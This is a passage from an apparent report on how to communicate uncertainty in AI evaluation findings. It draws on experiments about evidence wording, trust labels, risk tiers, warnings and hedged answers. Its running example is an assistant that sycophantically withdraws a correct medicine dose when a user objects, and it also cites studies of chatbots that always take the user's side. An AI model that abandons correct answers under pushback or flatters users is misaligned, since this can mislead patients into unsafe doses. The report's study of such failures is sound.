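The 2022 experiments by Schneider and colleagues, with 6,489 people in the UK, used the COVID-19 death rate. Telling people that the quality of the evidence "could be high or could be low" reduced trust about as much as calling it low. Adding a reason, such as a lack of data or disagreement between experts, made no significant difference. So giving a reason probably won't restore trust, but a regulator can use it to see what the next test should fix.

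A grade also has to be understandable. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel trials in the US and Norway that analysed responses from 995 people who don't wear glasses. Everyone read a summary of a study on whether glasses protect against COVID-19. The summary described the overall certainty of the evidence in plain language ("not very confident"), in the language of GRADE (a system for rating medical evidence), or not at all. Each version came with or without a margin of error. The correct answer to "How sure are you about the effect?" was "mixed but more unsure than sure". The table shows how many people chose the correct answer.

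| Wording of overall certainty | US, no margin | US, with margin | Norway, no margin | Norway, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 22% | 42% | 46% |
| Plain language | 37% | 28% | 53% | 37% |
| GRADE language | 33% | 22% | 42% | 48% |

Plain language helped, but adding the margin of error removed most of the benefit. More people then called the evidence "very unsure", which was too pessimistic. The margin did help some people understand sampling error. About 27% of those who saw it correctly concluded that glasses might slightly reduce or slightly increase the risk, compared with 2% of those who didn't see it, but the other 73% who saw it misread it.

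The example was hard because the effect was small and the margin included the possibility that glasses do harm. The dose test is easier, since the assistant withdraws correct doses at either end of the range. But the trials show that readers can confuse two statements of uncertainty with each other, even when both are accurate.

### Dismissal and false reassurance

Companies and health authorities often worry that people will ignore a finding if they admit doubt about it. Some evidence supports this worry. In the US trial by Holst and colleagues, 36% of people who saw neither a statement of certainty nor a margin said they would probably wear glasses, or recommend them, during a surge in infections. Among those who saw plain language and the margin, the share was about 20 points lower. *Navigating doubt* found that uncertainty about a new medicine made it seem less effective and less acceptable,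 whatever the source of the uncertainty.

Neither result is clearly a failure of communication, because people have good reason to be less keen on a measure when the evidence for it is weak. A message does harm when it expresses more doubt than the evidence justifies. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced a clear statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one that stressed uncertainty. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) compared the two versions in an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), people who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less.

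That experiment tested more than uncertainty, though. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the new text also included the claim that "studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities", an accusation that could lower trust by itself.

However, unwarranted certainty can reduce trust later. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment in which 800 people were shown a fictitious announcement that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. The health authority expressed no uncertainty, uncertainty without an explanation, or uncertainty with one. The participants then learned that the announcement had been wrong. Trust fell less if the authority had admitted uncertainty, and explaining the uncertainty didn't appear to do any harm, according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024).

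A trial on COVID-19 vaccines, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, similarly concludes that certainty can have benefits at first but do damage in the long run if the evidence doesn't warrant it. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that when people learned that a vaccine worked less well than the government had announced, their trust in the government's representative fell, but by less among those whose first message had conveyed uncertainty.

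This matters for AI findings because companies will often have to revise them. A test with scripted users is usually a first attempt, and a later study of real conversations may well give a different rate.

False reassurance is harder to assess, because doubt can make an effect seem smaller or larger. In the studies of eye protection and medicines, doubt about a benefit made it look smaller, but in the CDC experiment, doubt about a product's safety made the product look more dangerous. A notice that the evidence on withdrawn doses is weak might lead some users to think the problem is probably imaginary and others to think the company is hiding something worse. We can't tell from these experiments which reaction would be more common.

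The report can limit both reactions by saying whether the true rate is likely to be higher or lower than the measured one, and by giving advice that holds across the plausible range of rates. For example, it is sensible to check a dose that the assistant has changed, whether the assistant withdraws correct doses in 5 or in 50 of every 1,000 such conversations. A company should also apply the same standard to good news. If it calls the evidence weak when version 1 fails, it can't present version 2's lower failure rate on the same script as proof that real users are safe.

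### A two-sentence template

The evidence suggests giving the rate and its range in one sentence and the quality of the evidence, in plain words, in the next:

> [Version] did [behaviour] in about [rate] of [reference class] ([range], allowing for chance). We are [very, fairly or not very] confident that this rate applies to [the people or situations that matter to the reader], because [main reason]. The actual rate for them could be [higher / lower / higher or lower].

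For version 1 of the assistant:

> Version 1 withdrew a correct dose in about 16 of every 1,000 test conversations in which a scripted user objected once (12 to 20, allowing for chance). We are not very confident that this rate applies to real users, because we wrote all the conversations ourselves. The rate for real users could be higher or lower.

The comparison between versions deserves a different second sentence. Both versions faced the same script, so a flaw in the script is less likely to explain the gap between them than to distort either rate:

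> On the same script, version 2 withdrew the dose about 8 fewer times per 1,000 conversations (3 to 12 fewer, allowing for chance). We are fairly confident that version 2 is also better for real users, because both versions faced the same objections, though the improvement for them could be larger or smaller.

Nobody appears to have tested this template on users of AI models. Its use of "not very confident" instead of a formal grade is based mainly on the trials by Holst and colleagues, in which most people still misjudged how sure they could be.

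A phone screen may have room for only one statement of uncertainty. For the dose test, that should be the second sentence, about real users. Sampling error could plausibly move the rate from 16 in 1,000 to 12 or 20, which wouldn't change what any reader does. The rate among real users could be much further from 16, and a reader who saw only the range would have no way to know that.

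## Scores, labels and confidence tiers

Many readers will see only a score out of 100, a seal on a product page, or a category such as "moderate concern", rather than a rate with its range. Each of these replaces several facts with one, which helps a hurried reader as long as the missing facts wouldn't have changed their decision.

### A score that rises as dose failures multiply

Suppose the company behind the dose test publishes a "user care score", the average of four test results. Each test measures the share of conversations in which the assistant behaved well. The numbers for version 3 are invented.

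| Test | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises weak writing honestly | 70% | 88% |
| Admits when it doesn't know | 80% | 90% |
| Cites only real sources | 85% | 92% |
| Keeps a correct dose | 99.2% | 96% |
| Score | 83.6 | 91.5 |

The score rises by almost eight points in version 3, but withdrawals of correct doses also rise, from 8 to 40 in 1,000. A student who wants feedback on an essay should update, but someone who asks about prescriptions should not, and they couldn't tell that from the score alone.

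Changing the weights would hardly help. If the other three tests shared the remaining weight equally, the dose test would need more than 78% of the total for the score to fall. A fivefold increase in a rare failure lowers a test's success rate by only 3.2 percentage points, while modest progress on a common failure raises it by 10 or 18. Averages of success rates therefore tend to hide the rare, serious failures that affected people most need to know about.

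Radiologists in the US avoid this problem. They have to categorise a whole mammogram by the finding of most concern, not by an average, according to *How to improve your breast cancer program*. Version 3 would get a lower score if the score were based only on the most serious failure, the withdrawn doses. But that score would ignore real progress on the other three tests, and one badly designed test could determine the result.

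A single number works better when it measures one thing that the reader needs. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could hand over tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which indicated how well it would handle new cases. Participants who saw only the accuracy score usually avoided the poor systems and did better than those who saw neither score, although the benefit shrank when poor systems made up most of the pool. They chose better systems for the tasks they handed over, but didn't hand over more tasks.

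Another group saw both scores for a pool with many poor systems. They avoided the poor ones but, even with full information, gave only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they could have by handing over everything. The experiment supports publishing one relevant measure, but it didn't test an average of unrelated behaviours.

### Labels and seals

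A seal shows that a product passed, but not how narrowly it passed, which version the certifier tested or what the test covered. If a product has no seal, readers can't tell whether it failed or nobody assessed it. A label with several levels solves only this last problem, and only if every product has to carry one.

People respond to such labels even when they contain almost no information. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people made-up smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light. The colour supposedly combined seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI, but Pfeuffer had assigned it at random. Participants read about the criteria, but not how the label combined them or where the cut-offs were. Greener labels increased trust, acceptance, intention to use the product and the price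 people would pay. People who rated their own AI knowledge more highly responded more strongly to the colours.

This was reasonable, since participants had little else to go on. But it means a rise in trust doesn't show that a label is informative. Pfeuffer also found that people rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light. A company with poor results would therefore gain by leaving the label off.

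Other experiments have had mixed results:

- Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews, people said that labels could ease worries about their data, but worries about how well a model performs were harder to address.
- *Beyond Black Boxes* reports three studies in which a certification label raised trust and intention to use a system, while seeing labelled systems lowered trust in unlabelled ones.
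- Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference to trust unless people trusted the institution that issued them. Participants understood verification seals the least, yet wanted verification the most.
- Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgements of specific situations, but it made the AI seem easier to use and more benevolent.

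*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses one possible explanation, that labels matter most for systems that already seem moderately trustworthy and have little effect on those that seem very trustworthy or very untrustworthy. The practitioners interviewed for that study valued labels because people without technical training can take them in quickly.

More trust can also make people less careful. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, cite an experiment in which certification raised people's trust in an AI system before they used it and made them less vigilant, although the effect depended on their experience with the system. For the dose test, a "tested for medical safety" seal might discourage the checking that protects users from the remaining failures.

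Warning labels have the opposite aim, but they too seem to affect opinions more than behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, but had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. A small benefit remains possible, because the result doesn't rule out a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how strongly people believed they were in the right. A banner that read only "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable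 effect on anything the study measured.

Most of these studies measured trust or intention. Few tested whether people understood the label, and none can show that a label made people trust good systems more than bad ones, because that requires systems whose quality the researchers know.

### Impact cards

An impact card keeps more of the information. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues designed a one-page summary of an AI system's risks, benefits, data, accuracy and contacts for complaints. They tested it with 235 people in the US. Each person wrote an email for or against each of two systems: a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Participants used the card for one system and a full report for the other. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer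 had used.

| Group | Email quality, report | Email quality, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| General public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Participants wrote better emails in less time, which is stronger evidence than a rise in trust because they had to use what they had read. Most people also preferred the card, including 70% of the general public.

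However, the scoring may have favoured the card. To get the top mark, an email had to make specific arguments about topics such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards, which are also the card's main sections. The full report contained the same material in longer form, but the card may have worked partly as a checklist for writing the email. Bogucka and colleagues didn't ask factual questions, so we can't tell whether readers understood any single number better. Some participants also thought the card was too simple for a complex decision.

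The card shows the system's risk level under the EU AI Act, which is "high" for the facial-recognition checkout. This level depends on the system's purpose, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how often the system goes wrong. A card for the dose test would need to distinguish the risk level from the error rate.

### Breast-imaging categories

Tiers are most useful when each one leads to a decision. The best-known example is BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for reporting breast images, which combines a final assessment with specific management recommendations. These are the categories in the 2013 edition, with the chances of cancer as given in *BI-RADS Classification*, a teaching guide:

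| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | None given | More images, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1 | Negative | 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Under 2% | Another scan, usually after six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | 2% to 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
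| 6 | Cancer already confirmed | Known | Treatment |

Category 4 covers chances of cancer from 2% to 95%, so it puts a woman with a 3% chance together with one whose chance is 90%. That makes sense for choosing the next step, because both need a biopsy. In AuntMinnie's *New BI-RADS uncouples assessment and management*, a radiologist says that suspicious calcium deposits need a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 2%. But the two women will feel very differently about the wait, so radiologists can divide the category into 4A (2% to 10%), 4B (10% to 50%) and 4C (50% to 95%).

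The 2013 edition also let radiologists separate the assessment from the action. For example, they can call a painful cyst benign and still recommend draining it. Each tier's action is therefore a default that a professional can change for a particular patient. The 2025 edition, which Minichetti et al. (2026) review in *BI-RADS v2025 key updates and implications for breast imaging practice*, clarified categories 0 and 6 but kept the general approach.

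Radiologists don't apply the categories very consistently. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa, which removes the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers agree on 60% of images and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. Perfect agreement gives 1. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* reports these values for ultrasound images of breast masses:

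| Category | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 4A | 0.34 |
| 4B | 0.22 |
| 4C | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| All categories | 0.35 |

Readers agreed most on category 5, where the signs of cancer are strongest, and least on 4B, the middle subdivision of category 4. They agreed less on each subdivision than on category 4 as a whole, so the finer tiers implied more precision than the readers could reliably provide.

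Even so, the categories can be accurate on average. *How to improve your breast cancer program* notes that the share of cases in each category that turn out to be cancer is mostly consistent between radiologists. Two radiologists could both be right about how often their category 4 cases are cancer while disagreeing about which patients belong in that category.

Disagreements about tiers matter most when they change the action taken. *Diagnostic performance and interobserver agreement of O-RADS US v2022* tested a similar system for ovarian masses. Two sonographers chose the same category for 270 of 282 masses. They differed by one category on the other 12, and only three of those disagreements crossed the study's diagnostic threshold. This result is much better than the breast study's, but it comes from only two readers and from patients who had all had surgery.

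If evaluators have measured a rate and published the cut-offs, a spreadsheet can assign the tier. Tiers for how serious a behaviour is or how good the evidence is require judgement, so people may disagree about them. Before publishing tiers like these, evaluators should have several people sort the same findings independently and count how often their choices would lead to different actions.

### Tiers that rank evidence

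The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts its findings into groups. Group 1 is for things that cause cancer in humans, 2A for those that probably do, 2B for those that possibly do, and 3 for those the agency can't classify. The groups rank how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer at all, not how much cancer it causes.

In 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which already included tobacco smoking. The groups don't measure the size of a risk, but many people took the classification to mean that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes. Estimates the World Health Organization quoted at the time attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year to diets high in processed meat, and about a million to tobacco.

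The same misunderstanding could easily arise with AI findings. Suppose evaluators have strong evidence that an assistant invents a phone number in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and weak evidence that it withdraws a correct dose in 50 of every 1,000. A scale of "confirmed", "probable" and "possible" would rank the invented phone numbers first. A user who saw only the labels would probably worry about the wrong problem.

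Both kinds of ranking are useful, but they need separate scales with names that can't be confused. A label such as "Evidence: strong" is safer than "Level 1". IARC's Group 3 is also worth copying because it lets the agency say that it can't reach a conclusion, much as genetics laboratories do when they report a "variant of uncertain significance".

### How people read the avalanche scale

The European Avalanche Danger Scale has five levels, from low to very high. The danger is meant to rise sharply from each level to the next. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 320 people who use Scottish avalanche forecasts, and 19 of the 24 professionals who write them, how likely a person would be to trigger an avalanche while crossing a large, steep slope at each level. These are their average answers:

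| Danger level | Users | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9% | 3% |
| Moderate | 24% | 17% |
| Considerable | 46% | 42% |
| High | 66% | 64% |
| Very high | 84% | 82% |

Users' answers rise by about the same number of points at each level, so the relative increase shrinks from 2.8 times between low and moderate to 1.3 times between high and very high. Studies of real avalanche risk have instead found increases of two to four times per level, and one analysis suggested ten times. Only 11% of users and 21% of forecasters gave answers in which every step was larger than the one before.

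Both groups also greatly overestimated the chance itself. One published analysis puts it at no more than about 1% on a fresh slope at the "considerable" level, but the average user estimated 46%.

The answer format explains some of this. People answered on a whole-number slider from 0 to 100, so nobody could enter 0.1%. Someone who thought the chance tripled at each level could only answer 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. But most people didn't crowd their answers at the bottom of the slider, so the format probably isn't the main reason.

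The scale's words were no clearer. When asked how many of 100 slopes would avalanche, forecasters and users gave similar averages, but individual forecasters were far apart:

| Triggering is... | Users' average | Forecasters' average | Forecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 28 | 23 | 2 to 50 |
| Likely | 50 | 48 | 8 to 64 |
| Very likely | 72 | 72 | 28 to 90 |

Ten of the 19 forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 or fewer. The question format had a large effect. Among users, 54% answered 50 or less when asked about 100 slopes, but only 16% to 18% did when asked for a percentage chance or a degree of certainty.

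Each danger level also combines how unstable the snow is, how widespread the unstable spots are, and how large an avalanche would be. Skiers can't tell from the level alone which of the three has changed. The study's questions covered only the chance of triggering an avalanche, so it can't show how people read the level as a whole.

Ebert and colleagues suggest several remedies but tested none of them. Forecasters could divide the levels into sub-levels, as the Swiss service does, to show readers where they are on the curve. This would work only if forecasters could assign the sub-levels consistently, and the breast-imaging results suggest this is hard. Forecasters could also describe the conditions, for example by calling an avalanche "very easy to trigger". An AI report could similarly say, "A single objection can be enough to make the assistant withdraw a correct dose." Users would learn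 when to be careful, but not how often the problem occurs.

They also suggest describing relative danger, such as "up to ten times higher than yesterday". They worry that people will ignore a realistic figure like 1% even though an avalanche can kill them. The concern is fair, but a report on AI behaviour can give both rates it compares and state the advice separately.

### When a result crosses a cut-off

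Suppose the company decides to show a warning in every conversation about doses if a version withdraws a correct dose in 1.5% or more of test conversations. Version 1's rate of 1.55% puts it in the upper tier, but its interval runs from 1.2% to 2.0%, so the true rate could be on either side of the cut-off. Even if the true rate is exactly 1.55%, a repeat of the test would give a rate below the cut-off about 38% of the time, and the warning would disappear although the assistant hadn't changed.

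A larger test is seldom a practical solution when the rate is this close to the cut-off. To tell 1.55% from 1.5%, the evaluators would need about 235,000 conversations. The company could change the rule instead:

| Rule | Version 1's tier | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use the measured rate | Upper | A repeat test could change the tier |
| Use the bottom of the interval | Lower | Small tests make a model look safer |
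| Use the top of the interval | Upper | Small tests make a model look worse |
| Add "borderline" if the interval includes the cut-off | Borderline | Readers still need to know what to do |
| Change the tier only after a clearly different result | Whichever it had before | A wrong tier can last for years |
| Use wide tiers, with cut-offs at 0.1%, 1% and 10% | 1% to 10% | Large improvements can go unnoticed |

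Basing the warning on the bottom of the interval gives companies an incentive to test less. A model with 10 failures in 400 conversations has a measured rate of 2.5%, but it would not get the warning because its interval starts at 1.4%. Using the top of the interval has the opposite effect. A model with no failures in 200 conversations would get the warning because its interval extends to 1.9%. That seems the better mistake for a safety warning, since the company can correct it by testing more.

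With wide tiers, version 1's interval no longer includes a cut-off, but version 2's interval of 0.5% to 1.1% includes the new one at 1%. Wide tiers would also put a model that fails 9% of the time in the same tier as one that fails 1.1% of the time. Sub-tiers would show that difference, but they would add cut-offs that an interval could include.

For the dose test, the company should probably call the result borderline and apply the upper tier's action. Checking a dose with a pharmacist takes a user little effort, and a wrong dose can be dangerous. If the action were to take the assistant offline, doing so unnecessarily would also cause harm, because people would lose a service that usually gives the correct dose. The company should decide on the rule before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the rule that gives the better tier.

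No rule can make 1.49% and 1.51% meaningfully different. Printing the rate beside the tier at least lets readers see how close they are.

### A checklist for tiers

Only one of these five items has direct experimental support, and that comes from probability words, not from tiers of AI behaviour.

| Item | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Each scale measures one thing | None found. The case rests on misreadings such as the one about processed meat |
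| The report publishes the cut-offs | Indirect. Pfeuffer's participants trusted a label that had no cut-offs |
| The number appears beside the tier | Direct, for probability words. Readers understood official terms better with the range in brackets |
| Each tier has an action | Indirect. Frightening messages work better with advice on how to respond |
| There is a category for "not enough evidence" | Indirect. People rated products without a label like those in the middle tier |

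The evidence about frightening messages comes from a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which Zhou and colleagues cite. The advice in those papers mostly concerned health, so it should apply reasonably well to a notice about medicine doses.

The "not enough evidence" tier needs an action too, or companies could avoid a bad tier by not testing. BI-RADS category 0 means the patient needs more images. The equivalent for an AI model could be a deadline for the company to finish the test, with advice for users until then.

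With all five items in place, an entry for version 1 might read:

> In test conversations, the assistant withdrew a correct dose at a rate of 15.5 in 1,000 (12 to 20, allowing for chance). This puts it in the upper tier (15 or more in 1,000), but the result is borderline. We don't have enough evidence to rate how often this happens with real users, and we will publish a study of real conversations by 1 March 2027. If the assistant changes a dose after you object, we recommend checking with a pharmacist before you take it.

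## Warning all users and testing the warning

Users see a score or a tier only if they look for it, but some findings have to reach everyone who uses the assistant. For the dose test, the company already has a short notice that gives the rate and recommends checking with a pharmacist if the assistant changes a dose after the user objects. The company still has to decide where to show the notice and find out whether people understand it.

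### Trust and appropriate reliance

Most studies of warnings measure trust, which is an attitude towards the whole system. Appropriate reliance, which means following an answer when it is right and not when it is wrong, protects users better. A warning can lower trust without improving appropriate reliance.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured appropriate reliance by having each participant answer a question alone, see advice from GPT-4o and answer again. Using only cases where the advice differed from the first answer, the researchers divided the share of good advice people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people can't tell good advice from bad, and a higher ratio is better.

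With invented numbers, a warning could have this effect:

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users follow | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong answers that users follow | 60% | 45% |
| Ratio | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Warned users follow a quarter fewer wrong answers, but they are no better at telling which answers are wrong. If the assistant gives 1,000 answers and 984 are right, warned users avoid about two more wrong answers and reject about 197 more right ones. That may be acceptable if users who reject an answer phone a pharmacist, but not if they skip a medicine.

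Researchers can easily miss this drawback in experiments, because they usually make the AI wrong about half the time. A warning that helps under those conditions may do harm when the AI is nearly always right.

### Disclaimers and published pages

A company can warn everyone in four main ways:

| Form | Who sees it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | Everyone, all the time | People stop noticing it |
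| Card shown once | Everyone, at sign-up or after an update | People may have forgotten it when the problem occurs |
| Message at the moment of risk | Users in certain conversations | Something has to detect the moment |
| Published page | People who look for it | Most users never will |

Bo and colleagues found some support for disclaimers. They asked 400 people to answer difficult logic questions and count the contents of jars in photographs. For one group, each AI answer ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information". This disclaimer was the only one of three interventions that significantly improved the ratio on the logic questions. The other two, highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the final answer, made people follow bad advice less often, but also seemed to make them follow good advice less often. None of the three improved the ratio on the jars.

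However, each participant saw the sentence only four times and had just tried to answer the same question alone. Someone who sees it under every reply for a year will probably read it less carefully.

The usual disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes", contains no instruction for the user. The attorneys general wanted a warning that is always visible, but in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a standing banner about flattery lowered trust without detectably changing people's judgement of their own conflicts. A stronger banner, which added that such flattery harms relationships and well-being, did no better. The researchers suggest that a general warning may not feel personally relevant, because people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

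A warning may not protect even a user who takes it seriously. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and keeps updating her beliefs about both the topic and the chatbot. She quickly becomes sceptical if the chatbot flatters her too much, but under other conditions she can still spiral into a false belief. This result comes from a mathematical model, not a study of people.

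A published page is the right place to state the finding in full, but it can't serve as the warning. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, most people who had a link to definitions never opened it.

### Cards that explain the risks

Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment that compared the standard disclaimer with cards that explain risks in detail. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five conditions. The 116 people in the baseline condition saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first read a series of cards, which came in four versions:

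| | Risks only | Risks and how they arise |
|---|---|---|
| General risks of language models | Version 1 | Version 3 |
| Risks specific to health | Version 2 | Version 4 |

Each risk card named a risk, explained it briefly, showed an example conversation about health and pointed out what was wrong with the reply. In one example, a user says they and their partner want to start a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. Versions 3 and 4 began with extra cards explaining how the models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities and that their sources are hard to trace. After a five-second delay, participants rated how important each card was and said whether they already knew the information.

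Everyone then clicked through the same five scripted conversations, which contained real ChatGPT answers from January 2026. Afterwards, they rated their trust in AI models for health information on 11 items, their comfort with using a chatbot or a search engine for each of five tasks, and their confidence in deciding when to use a model.

Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline condition and 2.73 among people who had read cards. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation (d), where a negative number means a lower rating after reading the cards.

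| Outcome | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI models for health information | −0.45 | −0.66 to −0.24 |
| Confidence about when to rely on them | −0.14 | −0.35 to 0.07 |
| Preference for a chatbot over search: medical questions | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| Living with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | −0.51 to −0.10 |
| Mental health support | −0.25 | −0.44 to −0.04 |
| Healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | −0.30 to 0.09 |
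| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | −0.26 to 0.14 |

The health-specific cards lowered trust further than the general ones (d = −0.26), although both used health examples. This supports writing warnings about the reader's situation. But the two sets came from different published lists of risks, so the difference may partly reflect which risks they covered. Explaining how risks arose had no clear effect on trust (d = −0.21, p = 0.07) and none on confidence.

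Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about when to rely on a model, but average confidence stayed about the same. Many participants wrote that they should be cautious and verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would verify or how.

In the baseline condition, people who knew least about AI trusted it most and were the most confident about when to use it. The cards lowered their trust more than other people's, which narrowed the gap. With the cards, confidence rose only among people with more AI knowledge, and it fell among those who don't enjoy analytical thinking. These analyses were exploratory, and AI knowledge was measured with only two multiple-choice questions. A fall in confidence isn't necessarily bad, since people who know little about AI may have been too sure of themselves.

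Companionship was the only task for which people preferred chatbots to search engines in every condition, and the cards didn't change this. Warnings could still affect people's use of chatbots for companionship, because search engines offer little companionship and the study didn't measure whether people would rather talk to a friend.

The experiment didn't measure whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so we can't say whether the fall in trust was an improvement. It also didn't test whether people understood the cards, what they later did with a real chatbot or how long the effect lasted. The baseline group read nothing instead of the cards, so some of the difference may come from spending several minutes thinking about risks.

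The cards described kinds of risk but gave no rates. Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably say how often a prompt to a general-purpose model leads to harm, so warnings should show where harm is likely. That is true of harm in general, but evaluators can measure how often a model does something narrow, such as withdrawing a correct dose. A card for the dose test could give both the situation in which this happens and the rate.

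### Assistants that express doubt

An assistant can also warn users by expressing doubt about a particular answer. In an early experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, whether or not they were right.

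| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |

People in the first row never saw the AI's answers, so their agreement is how often they reached the same answer on their own. Only the first-person wording made a significant difference compared with answers that expressed no doubt. It brought accuracy almost back to the level of people who had no AI.

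These gains depend on the high error rate. Expressing doubt in the first person raised users' accuracy by 8.4 points (from 43.6% to 52.0%) when the AI was wrong, but lowered it by 3.0 points (from 92.2% to 89.2%) when the AI was right. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, expressing doubt helps only when more than about 26% of the doubtful answers are wrong (3.0/(3.0 + 8.4)). This figure is a rough estimate, but it shows why an assistant shouldn't hedge everything it writes. Kim and colleagues advise regulators against blanket requirements and ask companies to test their wording with users.

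Later experiments tested more detailed signals. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty signal. The others saw either a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a source link | Answered correctly |
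|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

None of the signals significantly changed accuracy. Word highlighting made people agree with the AI more, perhaps because unhighlighted words looked reliable. People who saw the reasoning steps clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, so the steps seem to have replaced checking instead of encouraging it.

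The stated reason for the uncertainty also matters. In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 people predicted health insurance costs with help from an AI. They relied less on its predictions when it reported uncertainty, and the reduction was larger when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than when it came from gaps in the model's knowledge. The reduction alone doesn't show that they relied on the AI more appropriately.

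### A confident answer and a general finding

An assistant's confidence score is its estimate of how likely one answer is to be correct, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. A finding about the assistant's general behaviour is a rate over many conversations, so it can't show which answers are wrong.

In the dose test, the assistant's first answer was always correct, so a high confidence score would have been justified. After the objection, the assistant might have been just as confident in a wrong answer. A score of "95% confident" beside the new dose would then encourage the user to ignore the general warning.

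Users can also mistake the general rate for the chance that a changed dose was originally correct. The assistant withdrew 1.55% of correct doses, but the share of withdrawn doses that were correct can be much higher. Suppose 10,000 users object to a dose, the first answer was wrong for 100 of them, and the assistant corrects 90 of those errors. It also withdraws about 153 of the 9,900 correct doses, so 63% of the 243 doses it withdraws were correct. A user who sees the assistant change a dose therefore has much more reason to check than the general rate suggests, and the best time to tell them is when the change happens.

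### Messages at the moment of risk

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested such messages in everyday use. They built a browser extension in which a second AI model reviews each chatbot reply and marks possible problems, such as invented facts or overconfidence. Forty-five frequent users had the extension for two weeks but could see its marks only in the second week.

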